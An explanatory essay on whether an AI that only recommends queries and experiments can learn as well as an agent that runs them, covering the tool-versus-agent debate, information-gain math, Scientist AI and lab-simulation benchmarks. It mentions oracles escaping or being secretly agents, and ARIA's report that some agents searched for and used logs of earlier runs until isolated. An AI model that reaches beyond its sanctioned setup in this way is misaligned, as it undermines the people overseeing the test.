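# Can an AI That Only Recommends Queries and Experiments Match an Agent That Runs Them?

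## The dispute over oracles, tools and agents

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system whose only output is answers shown to people. An agent chooses actions, executes them itself, observes the results and continues. Since at least 2011, people who worry about advanced AI have argued over whether oracles could provide most of what people want from it without the dangers of a system that acts on its own.

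Much of the dispute is about action, such as whether advice on trading shares is as useful as a program that trades them. A narrower part is about knowledge. An agent can investigate something, find a surprise and change where it looks next. An oracle that can't do this may end up knowing less than an agent built from the same parts, which would make its answers worse even on questions that call for no action. But an oracle can name the experiment whose result it lacks, and a person can run it.

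### Four systems on one loop

This kind of learning is a loop: choosing a query, running it, observing the result and updating. Each pass is a round, which may include several queries run in parallel. Adaptivity means letting later queries depend on earlier results.

Suppose a brewery's fermentation keeps stalling and the brewer wants to know why. A fixed-data oracle takes the brewery's records and gives the most likely cause. If the records lack the reading needed to distinguish weak yeast from a cold tank, it can only give odds. A recommending oracle uses the same records but can also recommend measuring the temperature at the bottom of the tank at 4 a.m. The brewer takes the measurement and enters the result, and the oracle updates its answer and might then recommend a yeast count. The brewer is acting as a human relay, a person who carries out the recommended query and returns the result.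 An agent with read-only access can check the tank's sensors and search the web itself, but it can't change anything. A full agent can also run experiments, such as warming one tank, leaving the one next to it alone and comparing the two.

| System | Who chooses the next query | Who runs it | What the AI can change itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-data oracle | People, unaided | People | Nothing |
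| Recommending oracle | The AI | People, if they agree to | Nothing |
| Agent with read-only access | The AI | The AI, for lookups only | Nothing |
| Full agent | The AI | The AI | Whatever its tools can reach |

After t rounds, the history is h = (D, q₁, r₁, …, qₜ, rₜ), where D is the starting data, each q is a query and each r is its result. An agent and a recommending oracle both choose their next query as a function of h. If they use the same rule for choosing, and people run every query the oracle recommends and return every result in full, the two systems will have the same history after the same number of rounds and choose the same next query. The fixed-data oracle only ever has D. So the informational advantage (the extra knowledge gained by choosing what to observe next in light of earlier results) is in principle available to the recommending oracle too, at least for queries that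 a person is able to run. In practice, people skip requests, make mistakes in reporting results and work limited hours.

### Karnofsky's case for tools

The best-known case for oracles came from Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend donations to that institute, which worked on how to make a future superintelligence "friendly". One of his objections was that the institute neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

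Karnofsky's model of a tool was Google Maps, which scores routes by things like distance and likely traffic and shows the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. In his scheme, a tool and an agent both start by working out the action A that would maximise some parameter P given the existing data D. The agent then executes A, while the tool displays A along with the intermediate outcomes it would probably cause and other actions that score well. Karnofsky thought that for nearly all existing software, a programmer could separate the calculation from the execution and so choose to build either a tool or an agent.

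*Tools versus agents* describes an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans: kill all humans, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent executes whichever plan scores higher, while a tool displays its results for a person to read before anything happens. Karnofsky also claimed that a tool has no reason to mislead its reader, because neither of its instructions tells it to maximise anything in the world. For the same reason, he distinguished his tool from the "Oracle AI" that the institute's writers discussed, which they pictured as an agent locked in a box. However, his tool is also an oracle if judged by its output alone.

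Karnofsky and Tallinn had discussed the idea a year earlier, in a call and six weeks of email (*Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, 2011). Karnofsky sketched a program that would predict the outcome of every possible action from a fixed set of data, score each action by what the user wants, and report the best one. Tallinn worried that the prediction function hid all the hard problems. He also remarked that a trivial "master" program would turn the oracle into an agent by repeatedly querying it and acting on the answers, and Karnofsky agreed that it probably would. Tallinn predicted pressure to cut the time such a system spends waiting for humans. Karnofsky agreed but thought this hardly mattered, because the first reckless owner to switch one on would probably win outright.

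One objection to a system that works from fixed data is that it may need more data to score its options well, and collecting data is an action. Karnofsky answered in 2012 that the tool could display why and how it suggests collecting more data. He added that it might have a small set of safe, preset actions for collecting data, such as Google queries, and that people could gradually stop reviewing its proposals once these had proved sound. The 2012 tool was therefore already a recommending oracle, with optional read-only access.

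Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, described how he had changed his mind about the risk from AI. He had once thought the tool-agent distinction was a likely reason why experts seemed unworried. After getting to know the field, he concluded that no discipline could claim the relevant expertise, so the experts' apparent lack of worry carries little weight. This undoes an inference he had drawn from the distinction, but it doesn't affect whether a program can display an action instead of executing it.

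### Gwern's reply: agents act better

The fullest reply is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay that the pseudonymous writer Gwern published in 2016 and has since revised. Gwern argues that agents beat tools both in what they can do and in what they can learn.

The economic half is simpler. People seldom want advice for its own sake. A Google Maps user would rather be at the destination without having driven there. A human who approves each step also limits the speed of the whole process, by Amdahl's law. And as the machine improves, the human can stop adding anything or even make the results worse. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of engines. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the engine to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among the engine's suggestions, and from around 2007 human mistakes, even clicking on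 the wrong square, increasingly decided games. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the change, but he expects the pressure towards agents to continue.

Events have favored Gwern on this half of the dispute. In a 2023 forum thread, *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, one commenter credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing generative AI but judged that Gwern was winning, because developers were turning those systems into agents as fast as they could. They used roughly the method Tallinn had described, running a question-answering system in a loop. This is good evidence about what people will build, but it doesn't show how much an oracle's knowledge would have suffered if developers had not made it an agent.

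### Gwern's reply: agents learn better

Gwern starts from the observation that some data points are worth far more than others. An image classifier that has seen 99 dogs and one cat needs more cats, and more dogs will barely improve it. A program that can choose its data will pick cats. He applies the same idea at many levels. A neural network can choose which parts of an input to attend to, how long to compute, which examples to train on, how to set up its own architecture and, at the outermost level, what to try in the world.

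Most of these layers lie inside the computer, and an oracle can have them. Its network may use attention, and a search algorithm may have tuned its design, but the finished system still only prints answers. AlphaGo, the Go program that Gwern cites, reached professional strength by learning to predict human moves and became superhuman by playing against itself. Those games took place in software, where no one has a reason to insert a human. Karnofsky allowed for this in 2011, when he wrote to Tallinn that trial and error is quick if programmers fully understand the rules of an environment and can simulate it. He did not think anyone could simulate the whole world, and he expected his tool to do without trial and error there.

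Oracles and agents differ in that outermost layer. Solid statistical results support Gwern here. A trial whose results are analysed as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the sample that a fixed design would need. In active learning, a program picks which examples to have labelled, and there are proofs of how many labels this can save.

He also offers what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can decline to do anything except communicate, and it is then a tool. Where action is useless it therefore does as well as the tool, and where action helps it can do better. In symbols, let O be the set of strategies open to the oracle, A the set open to the agent and V(π) the value that strategy π achieves. Since O is contained in A,

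max V(π) over A ≥ max V(π) over O.

The inequality is sound, but it assumes two systems that are alike in everything else, including computing power, training, starting data and the access that people grant them. Their access can easily differ. A hospital might act on an oracle's suggestion of a biopsy but refuse to let any machine order one, leaving the agent with fewer biopsies to learn from. The inequality also compares the best strategy in each set, whereas a real agent has to find its best strategy. Gwern himself says that the agent needs enough data to learn to stop acting where action doesn't help, and a horizon long enough to benefit from its exploration. The result also depends on what V measures. If V counts only correct answers, the comparison ignores harm done along the way. When V includes that harm, the ideal agent still does at least as well as the oracle, but an agent trained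 in practice may do worse than an oracle that had no means of causing the harm.

Even if we grant all of this, the proof establishes only that an agent is "at least as good" as a tool. Gwern concedes that a reader could accept it and still consider the two equally intelligent.

Gwern's case for a wide gap assumes a tool that "merely gives its best guess on the static current dataset". If its owners gather more data, he expects them to bring back more of what it already has. This is a strong argument against a fixed-data oracle. But a recommending oracle would identify the data it lacks, and Gwern's own passage on active learning describes systems that do this. He compares them to children who ask their parents about whatever puzzles them most. The child runs no experiment, and all the gain comes from choosing the question. Gwern counts this as agency, but a system that only displays recommendations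 can also have this kind of agency.

He does rank the variants. A network that can ask for particular kinds of image beats one limited to its dataset, he writes, and one that can search Google Images itself does better still. The network that asks is a recommending oracle and the one that searches is an agent, but he doesn't quantify the difference between them there. One of his examples suggests that it is sometimes enormous. A robot arm learning to grip has to try its best sequence of finely calibrated movements, learn from the failure and try a better one, over and over, and a technician couldn't realistically carry out those movements by following written recommendations.

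Another of his examples supports the opposite conclusion. He points out that Google Maps is a poor example of a passive tool, because drivers follow its directions, their phones report the resulting traffic, and the company has every reason to run constant experiments on them to increase use. He calls the system a "secret agent", but it could equally be called an oracle whose recommendations millions of people carry out. It gets plentiful data in short rounds, so having people in the loop does not always leave a system short of information. However, no one supposes that the drivers are overseeing it.

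### Byrnes's defence of oracles

Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, granted that agents would be more useful but drew the opposite conclusion. Byrnes (2019) labelled his post, *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, "low confidence". In it, he assumes that someone has solved the technical problem and built a capable oracle that answers honestly and has no urge to escape. He then asks whether competition from agents would make that oracle pointless.

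He argues that if the oracle is too weak, people can ask it how to build a stronger one and make the changes themselves, or ask it how to build a safe agent. This bootstrapping is also a loop in which people carry out the AI's advice, so whatever slows other such loops can slow it too.

Byrnes's main argument is about coordination. Whatever safe AI people learn to build, somebody will be tempted to build a more powerful, less safe version, since an agent that must keep its impact low achieves less than one without that limit. Society must therefore eventually agree to stop somewhere, and Byrnes thinks the oracle stage is a good place. A rogue employee could remove an agent's restraints with a small code change, whereas turning an oracle into a free-roaming agent should take more work. The rule would also be simple: AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most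 intellectual tasks) may do nothing "except output pixels onto a screen". Outside auditors would have at least a chance of verifying compliance with that rule, but would find it much harder to decide how low an agent's impact must be.

The point about extra work looks weak given Tallinn's master program and how quickly developers wrapped chat systems in loops. Byrnes himself was unsure how high the barrier was, or whether it existed.

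One of Byrnes's commenters objected that humans who remain technically in the loop may make little practical difference, and that removing them can itself be the advantage, as in high-frequency trading. The commenter added that a company that had profited from every upgrade so far would insist that the next one was still narrow AI. Another commenter argued that an unconstrained agent will essentially always outdo an oracle and a human working together, and that nobody knows how to build an oracle that is not secretly an agent. This commenter also found the pixel rule physically incoherent, because a screen also alters the electromagnetic field around it and the brain of whoever reads it. Byrnes replied that he had deliberately assumed the technical problem away, and conceded that his comparison is moot if no form of coordination is possible.

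Byrnes was also asked whether Siri, Apple's voice assistant, would count as an agent if it could call the hospital as well as report the weather. He said it would, and added that an oracle would probably have no internet connection. That standard rules out even read-only access, whereas Karnofsky had been willing to let his tool query Google. A recommending oracle satisfies both men, since a request for an experiment is just more pixels on a screen. It is also the most capable of the four systems that Byrnes's rule permits, so following the rule means giving up whatever capability an agent has beyond that of a recommending oracle.

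In 2022 Byrnes added a note at the top of the post saying that it was old, had some errors and was "certainly not reflective" of his current thinking. He did not list the errors. The post is still the clearest statement of what society might gain from oracles.

### What the answer turns on

The oracle's disadvantage will vary from task to task. It depends partly on whether the oracle can pick good queries, because poor ones would leave it behind an agent however well humans ran them. It is not obvious that a system can pick good queries if its designers want it to have no stake in what happens next. Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals, faces this difficulty.

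How much a human intermediary slows a task depends on how many rounds the task needs and how long each one lasts. A robot learning to grip objects may need thousands of attempts, and a web search may need dozens of lookups that take about a second each. If a person had to read and retype every one, that work would take up nearly all the elapsed time. In a two-year drug trial, a week of human deliberation adds little delay.

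People also alter the information they relay. A brewer might report that the temperature was "normal" and leave out the number, or mention an odd smell from the tank that no query covered. The brewer can also refuse a request. How useful that is depends on what the refusal prevents, whether the brewer can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and whether the brewer is still reading them by the fortieth.

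## How a system that cannot act chooses an informative experiment

An oracle can judge whether a thermometer reading would be useful without being able to take one. It has to predict the reading under each explanation it is considering, then work out how much each possible reading would shift the odds between those explanations. Dennis Lindley proposed a measure of this usefulness in 1956.

### Expected information gain

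The measure is expected information gain: the reduction in uncertainty that a forecaster should expect, on average, from running an experiment. Let θ stand for the unknown, such as the cause of the brewery's stalled fermentation, x for an experiment and y for its result. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, give two equivalent formulas:

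EIG(x) = E[log p(θ | x, y) − log p(θ)]

EIG(x) = E[log p(y | θ, x) − log p(y | x)]

Here E is an average over all hypotheses and results, weighted by their probability. The first formula measures how much the result would sharpen beliefs about the cause. The second measures how much better someone who knew the cause could predict the result. Both formulas give the mutual information between hypothesis and outcome. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

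Suppose the brewer thinks a cold tank and weak yeast are equally likely, so the uncertainty is exactly one bit. The 4 a.m. temperature reading will come out low with probability 0.9 if the tank is cold and 0.1 if the yeast is weak. Whichever way it comes out, one explanation ends up at 90%. The uncertainty that remains is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits,

so the expected information gain is about 0.53 bits. Now compare a taste test that comes out sour with probability 0.6 under one hypothesis and 0.4 under the other. It leaves 0.97 bits of uncertainty and gains only about 0.03. To reach 90% confidence by taste alone, the brewer would need the independent verdicts for one cause to outnumber those for the other by six.

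These numbers depend on what the brewer already believes. If other evidence had made the cold tank 99% likely, the same temperature reading would provide only about 0.025 bits of information. The oracle therefore has to recalculate after every result, since a test that ranked first in one round may provide little information in the next.

The formula's ratings also depend on which hypotheses are on the list. If the cause is contaminated malt and nobody has thought of it, the formula will rate each test by how well it separates two wrong hypotheses.

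### Value of information

Expected information gain takes no account of what anyone will do with the answer. Value of information does: it is the expected improvement in a decision from learning a result before deciding. If a is an action and U(a, θ) is its payoff when the truth is θ, then

VOI(x) = E over y of [max over a of E[U(a, θ) | y]] − max over a of E[U(a, θ)].

Suppose the right remedy saves a batch worth $1,000 and the wrong one saves nothing. If the two remedies are equally likely to be right, choosing either has an expected payoff of $500. The temperature reading raises that to $900, so it is worth $400, while the taste test raises it to $600 and is worth $100. The reading provides about eighteen times as much information as the taste test, measured in bits, but is worth only four times as much money.

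A reading can also have a positive expected information gain but no value for the decision. If the brewer is already 95% sure that the tank is cold, the reading still has an expected gain of about 0.12 bits. But even a result that points to the yeast only lowers the probability of a cold tank to 68%, so the brewer would warm the tank either way.

An oracle can't calculate value of information without some statement of what its users want. It can calculate expected information gain from predictions alone, which makes that measure attractive to designers who want a system with no preferences about the world. But a system that uses this measure may recommend expensive measurements on questions nobody needs answered. People can partly correct for this by asking for a list of experiments with their expected gains and then considering cost and usefulness themselves, though they can choose only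 from the experiments listed.

### Planning several steps ahead

The simplest rule is to choose the experiment with the highest immediate expected gain. Kriz and colleagues point out that this can be a mistake when learning more later depends on first choosing an experiment that teaches little. For example, calibrating the brewery's thermometer gives zero bits about the yeast or the tank, so a system following this rule will always choose the taste test instead. But if an uncalibrated reading gives 0.03 bits and a calibrated one gives 0.53, calibrating the thermometer and then reading it is a much better pair of steps.

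A planner that looks ahead adds up the expected gains over the next K experiments, usually with a discount on the later ones. With K = 1, this is the one-step rule. The calculation grows quickly with K because each possible result leads to a different set of follow-up experiments. A recommending oracle also depends on people to finish the plan. If a brewer calibrates the thermometer but runs none of the later experiments, the brewer learns nothing about the beer.

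### The Scientist AI research cycle

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes how its proposed Scientist AI could choose experiments for people to run. The system assigns probabilities to theories that might explain the existing data, then proposes experiments likely to discriminate between those theories. After humans perform or simulate the experiments, the results are added to the data, and the system updates its probabilities and proposes new experiments.

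The middle of this cycle is the hard part because nobody can list and score every possible experiment. Bengio and colleagues propose using two neural networks for this part.

One is an information-gain estimator, which learns from simulated experiments. To make a training example, the system draws a candidate experiment, then a relevant theory in proportion to its current probability, and then a result in proportion to its probability under that theory. It uses these probabilities to calculate log [p(y | θ, x) / p(y | x)], and the estimator learns to predict that number from the description of the experiment. In the brewery, drawing "cold tank" and "low reading" gives log₂(0.9/0.5), or about +0.85, while drawing "cold tank" and "high reading" gives log₂(0.1/0.5), or about −2.32. The first pair is drawn nine times as often as the second, so the average is about 0.53, which is the expected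 information gain. A network trained on enough such draws should learn this average without anyone running the experiment.

The other network is the experiment generator, which Bengio and colleagues would train as a GFlowNet (generative flow network). A GFlowNet builds an object through a series of choices, such as an instrument, then a place, then a time. Training adjusts the probability of each choice until the network produces each finished object with probability proportional to its score, which here would be the estimated information gain. The name comes from picturing water in branching pipes, where the flow into each junction equals the flow out and the amount reaching each endpoint equals its score. If there were three possible experiments, worth 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 bits, a perfectly trained GFlowNet would propose them 50%, 40% and 10% of the time, whereas a system that always picked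 the highest score would propose only the first. The variety helps a laboratory that can run several experiments at once, and it limits the damage if the estimator has badly overrated one design. The Scientist AI would also act as a guardrail, screening out dangerous or unethical proposals.

This cycle is in some tension with another part of the same paper. Bengio and colleagues want the system to answer each query with no memory of earlier ones, and they warn that feeding its outputs and new observations into its next query would turn it into an agent. But the research cycle does feed new observations back, through the dataset, because otherwise the system would keep recommending the same experiments. So the loop as a whole has a memory even if the network doesn't. It differs from an agent's loop in that people decide which experiments to run and what enters the dataset.

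By 2026 most of this was still a proposal. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that LawZero, Bengio's organisation, is building, and says that much remains to be done. The design has an estimator, which gives probabilities, and a generator, which suggests hypotheses and arguments for the estimator to judge. It has no experiment generator. According to a footnote, if two theories fit all past observations equally well, the system averages across them and does not look for an experiment to decide between them. It also has no channel through which a user could give it a drive to look for one.

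This looks like a retreat from the 2025 plan, but users may not lose much. The second formula above uses only the probability of each theory and the probability of each result under each theory. A person who could get those from the estimator could calculate the rest in a spreadsheet. The person would then be the one trying to settle the question, and the system would only have made predictions.

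### Does choosing well have to be learned by acting?

Gwern's case for agents suggests an objection. Children learn which questions are worth asking by asking many of them, so a system that has never acted may be bad at recommending actions.

The objection does not distinguish between acting in training and acting in deployment. A system can practise choosing experiments in a simulator, much as AlphaGo practised by playing against itself, and still only recommend experiments once it is deployed.

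Kriz and colleagues trained a language model in this way on Twenty Questions. The model writes out its reasoning and then a question. A separate, larger language model estimates how likely each answer would be for every object on a fixed list, and those estimates determine the question's expected information gain. Training rewards reasoning and questions that score well, with credit for gains in later turns. The trained model gathered information better than methods that estimate information gain afresh before each question, and it used much less computation. The skill transferred to categories of object absent from training and to Medi-Q, a benchmark in which a model questions patients. But both tasks consist of asking questions in words, so these results are little evidence of how well the method would choose a dose or a temperature.

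A system may not even need to act in simulation. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, trained an open language model to forecast the results of experiments that other people had already run. They assembled 96,000 hypotheses from published work on how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes those cells depend on, and which genetic variants are associated with which human traits. For each hypothesis, the model is given up to 16 related results and estimates the probability that the decisive experiment, which it is not shown, supported the hypothesis. They trained it with scoring rules under which a forecaster does best by reporting its true probability.

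Igoe and colleagues measured forecasts by Brier score, the average squared error. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not significantly beat 0.25, although both could usually rank a supported hypothesis above an unsupported one. The best version of the trained model, Ibis0, scored 0.177. When the researchers used Ibis0 to choose experiments one after another, each experiment yielded about 2.5 times as much information as one chosen by the best frontier model.

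This is good evidence that a system can learn to choose experiments from a library, but the comparison isn't quite even. Ibis0 used an explicit estimator of expected information gain, while the frontier models chose in response to a prompt, so some of its advantage may come from the estimator's calculations. The learning also carried over only partly to a new field. A version trained on two of the three fields and tested on the third kept between 26% and 70% of its advantage in Brier score. Its confidence was still well calibrated, but it had lost much of its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones.

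The objection still holds where there are few records and simulators are poor, as with the gripping robot arm. A recommending oracle does receive real results in such fields, but only as many as people will produce for it.

### Tests in simulated laboratories

Off-the-shelf language models are poor at choosing informative experiments. *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (2025) found that instruction-tuned models, both open and proprietary, did not use experimental feedback when choosing the next experiment. Two tests from 2026 added more structure around the model.

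*LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to propose hypotheses and ordinary software to compare them. A small model generates many candidate mechanisms, and a larger one condenses them into a leading hypothesis, some rivals and regions worth testing. The software then picks the experiment on which the candidates' predictions disagree most. After each result, it refits the candidates and resamples the data to check whether the leading hypothesis holds up. Once it does, the system switches to experiments that pin down the details. This resembles maximising expected information gain, except that the list of hypotheses keeps changing.

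The researchers tested the system on physics laws altered so that memory wouldn't help, on 57 simulated enzyme reactions and on 45 simulated gene networks. Every method had a limited number of experiments. The table gives the share of tasks in which each method recovered a formula of the right form.

| Method | Chooses its experiments? | Altered physics laws | Enzyme reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
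| PySR, a formula-finding program, on fixed data | No | 24.1% | 7.9% |
| Bayesian optimisation | Yes | 24.5% | 5.3% |
| Bayesian experimental design | Yes | 11.1% | 31.6% |
| Language model alone | Yes | 6.5% | 0% |
| LLM-AutoSciLab | Yes | 67.6% | 35.1% |

On the physics laws, a program that could not choose its data did about as well as Bayesian optimisation and better than Bayesian experimental design. Choosing experiments evidently helps little when a system is considering the wrong candidate explanations. The enzyme results support this. On textbook reactions, Bayesian experimental design beat LLM-AutoSciLab by 78% to 56%. On the hardest reactions, which involve mechanisms outside the standard library, Bayesian experimental design scored zero and LLM-AutoSciLab scored 43%.

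*LLM-AutoSciLab* reports that its system recovered 31.1% of the gene network graphs exactly, compared with 6.7% for GIES, the best method working from fixed data, and 2.2% for experiments chosen at random. These systems differ in many ways besides how they choose experiments, so the most relevant comparison is the one in which Kabra and colleagues removed only the hypothesis-guided choice. Performance then fell substantially on all three benchmarks.

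The claim that the system is two to five times more efficient than its strongest competitors deserves some caution. According to the paper's appendix, GIES needed only 1.3 times as many samples to match the system on gene networks. The main results also come from noiseless simulators, and even moderate noise sharply reduced exact recovery of the gene networks. However, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini, a small model well behind the frontier by 2026, and stronger models might propose better hypotheses.

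The other test comes from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of research. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, built a system called Albert and ran it in five virtual worlds, one each for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each world had about five hidden rules unlike those on Earth, and three to six instruments.

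Albert divides its work among several roles, all played by a language model. An Explorer takes some first measurements. A Theorist proposes hypotheses and experiments, a Director picks an experiment, and a Technician runs it under instructions not to invent its own plan. If a person took the first measurements and ran the experiments, the rest of Albert would be a recommending oracle.

Rowstron and Chadha ran each model three times per world, for up to 24 hours, and counted the rules found in its best run. GPT-5.5 found all five chemistry rules, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the causal world, Gemini found every relationship and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics. So current models can discover unfamiliar rules by experiment, at least some of the time. The scoring is generous, since it takes the best of three runs and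 doesn't penalise false rules. Rowstron and Chadha also made no comparison with random or preplanned experiments, so we can't tell from the scores how much the Director's choices contributed.

In early runs, some agents searched for the logs of previous attempts and tried to use what they found, until the researchers isolated the runs from one another. An oracle that only makes recommendations would have had to ask someone to open the logs.

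In ARIA's second benchmark, the number of experiments varied widely between models. The models had to find the best mixture of 40 compounds from noisy measurements, and they lost points for each experiment after the first fifteen. When they could write their own analysis code, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average but ran about 159 experiments per attempt. GPT-5.4 ran about 35, or about 22 when it could also keep notes on strategy from earlier attempts. In a simulator, the extra experiments used computing time and lowered the score somewhat. If people had to run them, Gemini 3.1 would require about seven times as much laboratory work as GPT-5.4 with notes.

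## How much is gained by letting each query depend on the last

An oracle that relies on a person to run its queries can still base each one on earlier results, but the person limits how many rounds it gets. It sits between a system that must name all its queries at once and one that can run thousands of rounds. How far it falls behind the agent depends on how much the extra rounds help, which varies enormously between problems.

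### Searching in one round, three rounds or twenty

Suppose a program's developers have kept 1,000,000 successive versions of it. A fault appeared in one version and has been in every version since. The developers want to find the first faulty version, and a test shows only whether a given version has the fault.

If they must choose all their tests in advance, they need 999,999, one for every version except the last. With two rounds, they can first test 999 evenly spaced versions, dividing the history into 1,000 blocks of 1,000. The results show which block contains the first faulty version, and they can find it with another 999 tests within that block, for a total of 1,998.

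The same reasoning works for any number of rounds. Running q tests at once splits the remaining candidates into q + 1 blocks. In the worst case the answer lies in the largest block, which holds at least 1/(q + 1) of the candidates. To get from N candidates down to one in r rounds, the developers therefore need

(q₁ + 1)(q₂ + 1)…(qᵣ + 1) ≥ N.

For a given product, the sum of the factors is smallest when they are all equal, so each factor should be N^(1/r). Each round then takes N^(1/r) − 1 tests, for a total of

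r(N^(1/r) − 1).

| Rounds | Tests per round | Total tests for 1,000,000 versions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999,999 | 999,999 |
| 2 | 999 | 1,998 |
| 3 | 99 | 297 |
| 6 | 9 | 54 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 |

The formula gives 19.9 tests for twenty rounds, which rounds up to 20, or one per round. More than twenty rounds can't help, because no single test is guaranteed to rule out more than half of the candidates. *Searching, Sorting, and Cake Cutting in Rounds* (Brânzei, Paparas and Recker, 2020) gives an algorithm that needs at most rN^(1/r) queries and proves that no algorithm, even a randomized one, can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

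Almost all of the gain comes from the second and third rounds. An agent that runs twenty rounds saves only 34 tests compared with an oracle limited to six rounds. That saving is negligible if each test takes a second of computer time, but it matters if each one uses up a laboratory animal. The six-round plan also assumes that someone can run nine tests at once. A brewer with a single tank has to run them one after another, and might as well look at each result before choosing the next test.

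The gain is also much smaller if the candidates have no order. Suppose exactly one of a million sealed boxes contains a ring, and the only test is to open a box. Each empty box rules out only itself, so seeing the results lets the searcher stop once the ring turns up but doesn't help in choosing the next box. Brânzei and colleagues show that a search of N boxes in r rounds that is certain to succeed opens about N(r + 1)/(2r) boxes on average. For a million boxes, that is 1,000,000 in one round, 750,000 in two and about 500,000 with unlimited rounds.

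### Large gains and no gains

A similar search for a threshold arises in machine learning when a program has to learn the cut-off above which the right label is "yes" and can ask a person to label examples. If the examples are chosen at random, the program needs on the order of 1/ε labels to get its error rate below ε. Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* describes a method that needs only about log(1/ε) labels, in which the program collects about 1/ε unlabelled examples, puts them in order and runs a binary search. For an error rate of one in a thousand, that is roughly ten labels instead of a thousand. By the formula above, a program limited to three rounds would need about 27.

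This assumes that a clean cut-off exists and that every label is right. One wrong label early in a binary search sends the program into the wrong half, and its later queries won't correct the mistake unless it goes back to check.

A small change to the problem can eliminate the gain. Suppose the right label is "yes" inside some interval and "no" on both sides of it. Dasgupta divides the line into 1/ε separate slices, each containing a fraction ε of the examples, and supposes that the interval is one of these slices. A "no" then rules out only the slice it came from, as with the boxes. Any method, adaptive or not, needs on the order of 1/ε labels for some of these intervals. The same is true when the examples lie on a circle and a straight line cuts off a small arc.

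Larger intervals are much easier to find. If the interval covers a fifth of the examples, about five random queries will find a point inside it, and two binary searches then locate its ends. So even within one class of problems, the number of labels needed can range from order log(1/ε) to order 1/ε, depending on the true interval. An oracle's users generally won't know in advance which case applies.

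*The true sample complexity of active learning* disputes the pessimistic reading of such results, arguing that active learning helps "in the limit", often exponentially, in many problems where researchers believed it did not. The interval example shows how both claims can be true. For any particular interval, the number of queries needed to find it is fixed, and only the number needed to locate its ends grows with the accuracy required. But finding the interval may still take more queries than anyone can run.

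Dasgupta also describes a case where querying a second kind of example solves the problem. He adds a few of these to the circle, chosen so that even a line cutting off a tiny arc splits them evenly. A binary search on them shows where to look on the circle, and the total number of queries falls back to order log(1/ε). But the learner may have to collect an enormous number of unlabelled examples before it finds one of the second kind. A recommending oracle might do better here than an agent with a fixed set of instruments, if it can describe the measurement it needs and people can find a way to make it.

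In some problems, adaptivity gains nothing at all. Suppose each result is a linear function of the unknowns plus noise, and that both the noise and the initial uncertainty follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. If Σ₀ is the initial covariance of the unknowns, σ² is the noise variance and x₁ to xₙ are vectors describing the experiments, then the uncertainty left afterwards is

Σₙ = (Σ₀⁻¹ + σ⁻²(x₁x₁ᵀ + … + xₙxₙᵀ))⁻¹.

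The results do not appear in this formula. They change the best estimate of the unknowns but not its precision, so people can work out the most informative set of experiments before running any of them. In this case, an oracle with one round therefore learns as much as an agent with a thousand rounds. For example, if a thermometer's error has an initial variance of 4 and each calibration reading has a noise variance of 1, three readings will reduce the variance to 1/(1/4 + 3), or about 0.31, whatever the readings are.

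This result assumes that the noise level is known, the relationship is linear and the aim is to measure all the unknowns accurately. If the brewer instead wants to find the fermentation temperature that gives the best beer, early results matter because they show which temperatures are no longer worth testing.

### Problems that need only a few rounds

Group testing is a practical example of how much two rounds can achieve. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 blood samples, about 1% of them infected. Testing each sample separately takes 10,000 tests. In the scheme that Robert Dorfman proposed in 1943, the laboratory tests pools of mixed samples, then retests each sample from the positive pools. With pools of eleven, this takes about 910 tests in the first round and 1,050 in the second, or 1,960 in total. Even a fully adaptive scheme would need at least about 808 tests on average, because the infection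 status of all the samples contains about 808 bits of information and a test with two possible results provides at most one bit. Two rounds therefore achieve most of the possible reduction in tests.

Mathematicians usually study a stricter version of the problem, in which the method must identify every infected sample with certainty, whichever ones they are. Let t be the number of samples and s the largest number that could be infected. *On a Hypergraph Approach to Multistage Group Testing Problems* (2016) collects the known bounds. Fully adaptive testing needs about s log₂ t tests, and two-stage testing can manage with about 1.88 times as many. A single stage needs at least

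s² log₂ t / (2 log₂(e(s + 1)/2)).

With s = 100, a single-stage method needs at least seven times as many tests as a fully adaptive one. These figures use only leading terms, so they are accurate only for very large numbers of samples. *Group Testing in Arbitrary Hypergraphs and Related Combinatorial Structures* (2023) also concludes that the best two-stage methods are asymptotically as efficient as fully adaptive ones. It notes that two-stage procedures are of particular interest in biological screening.

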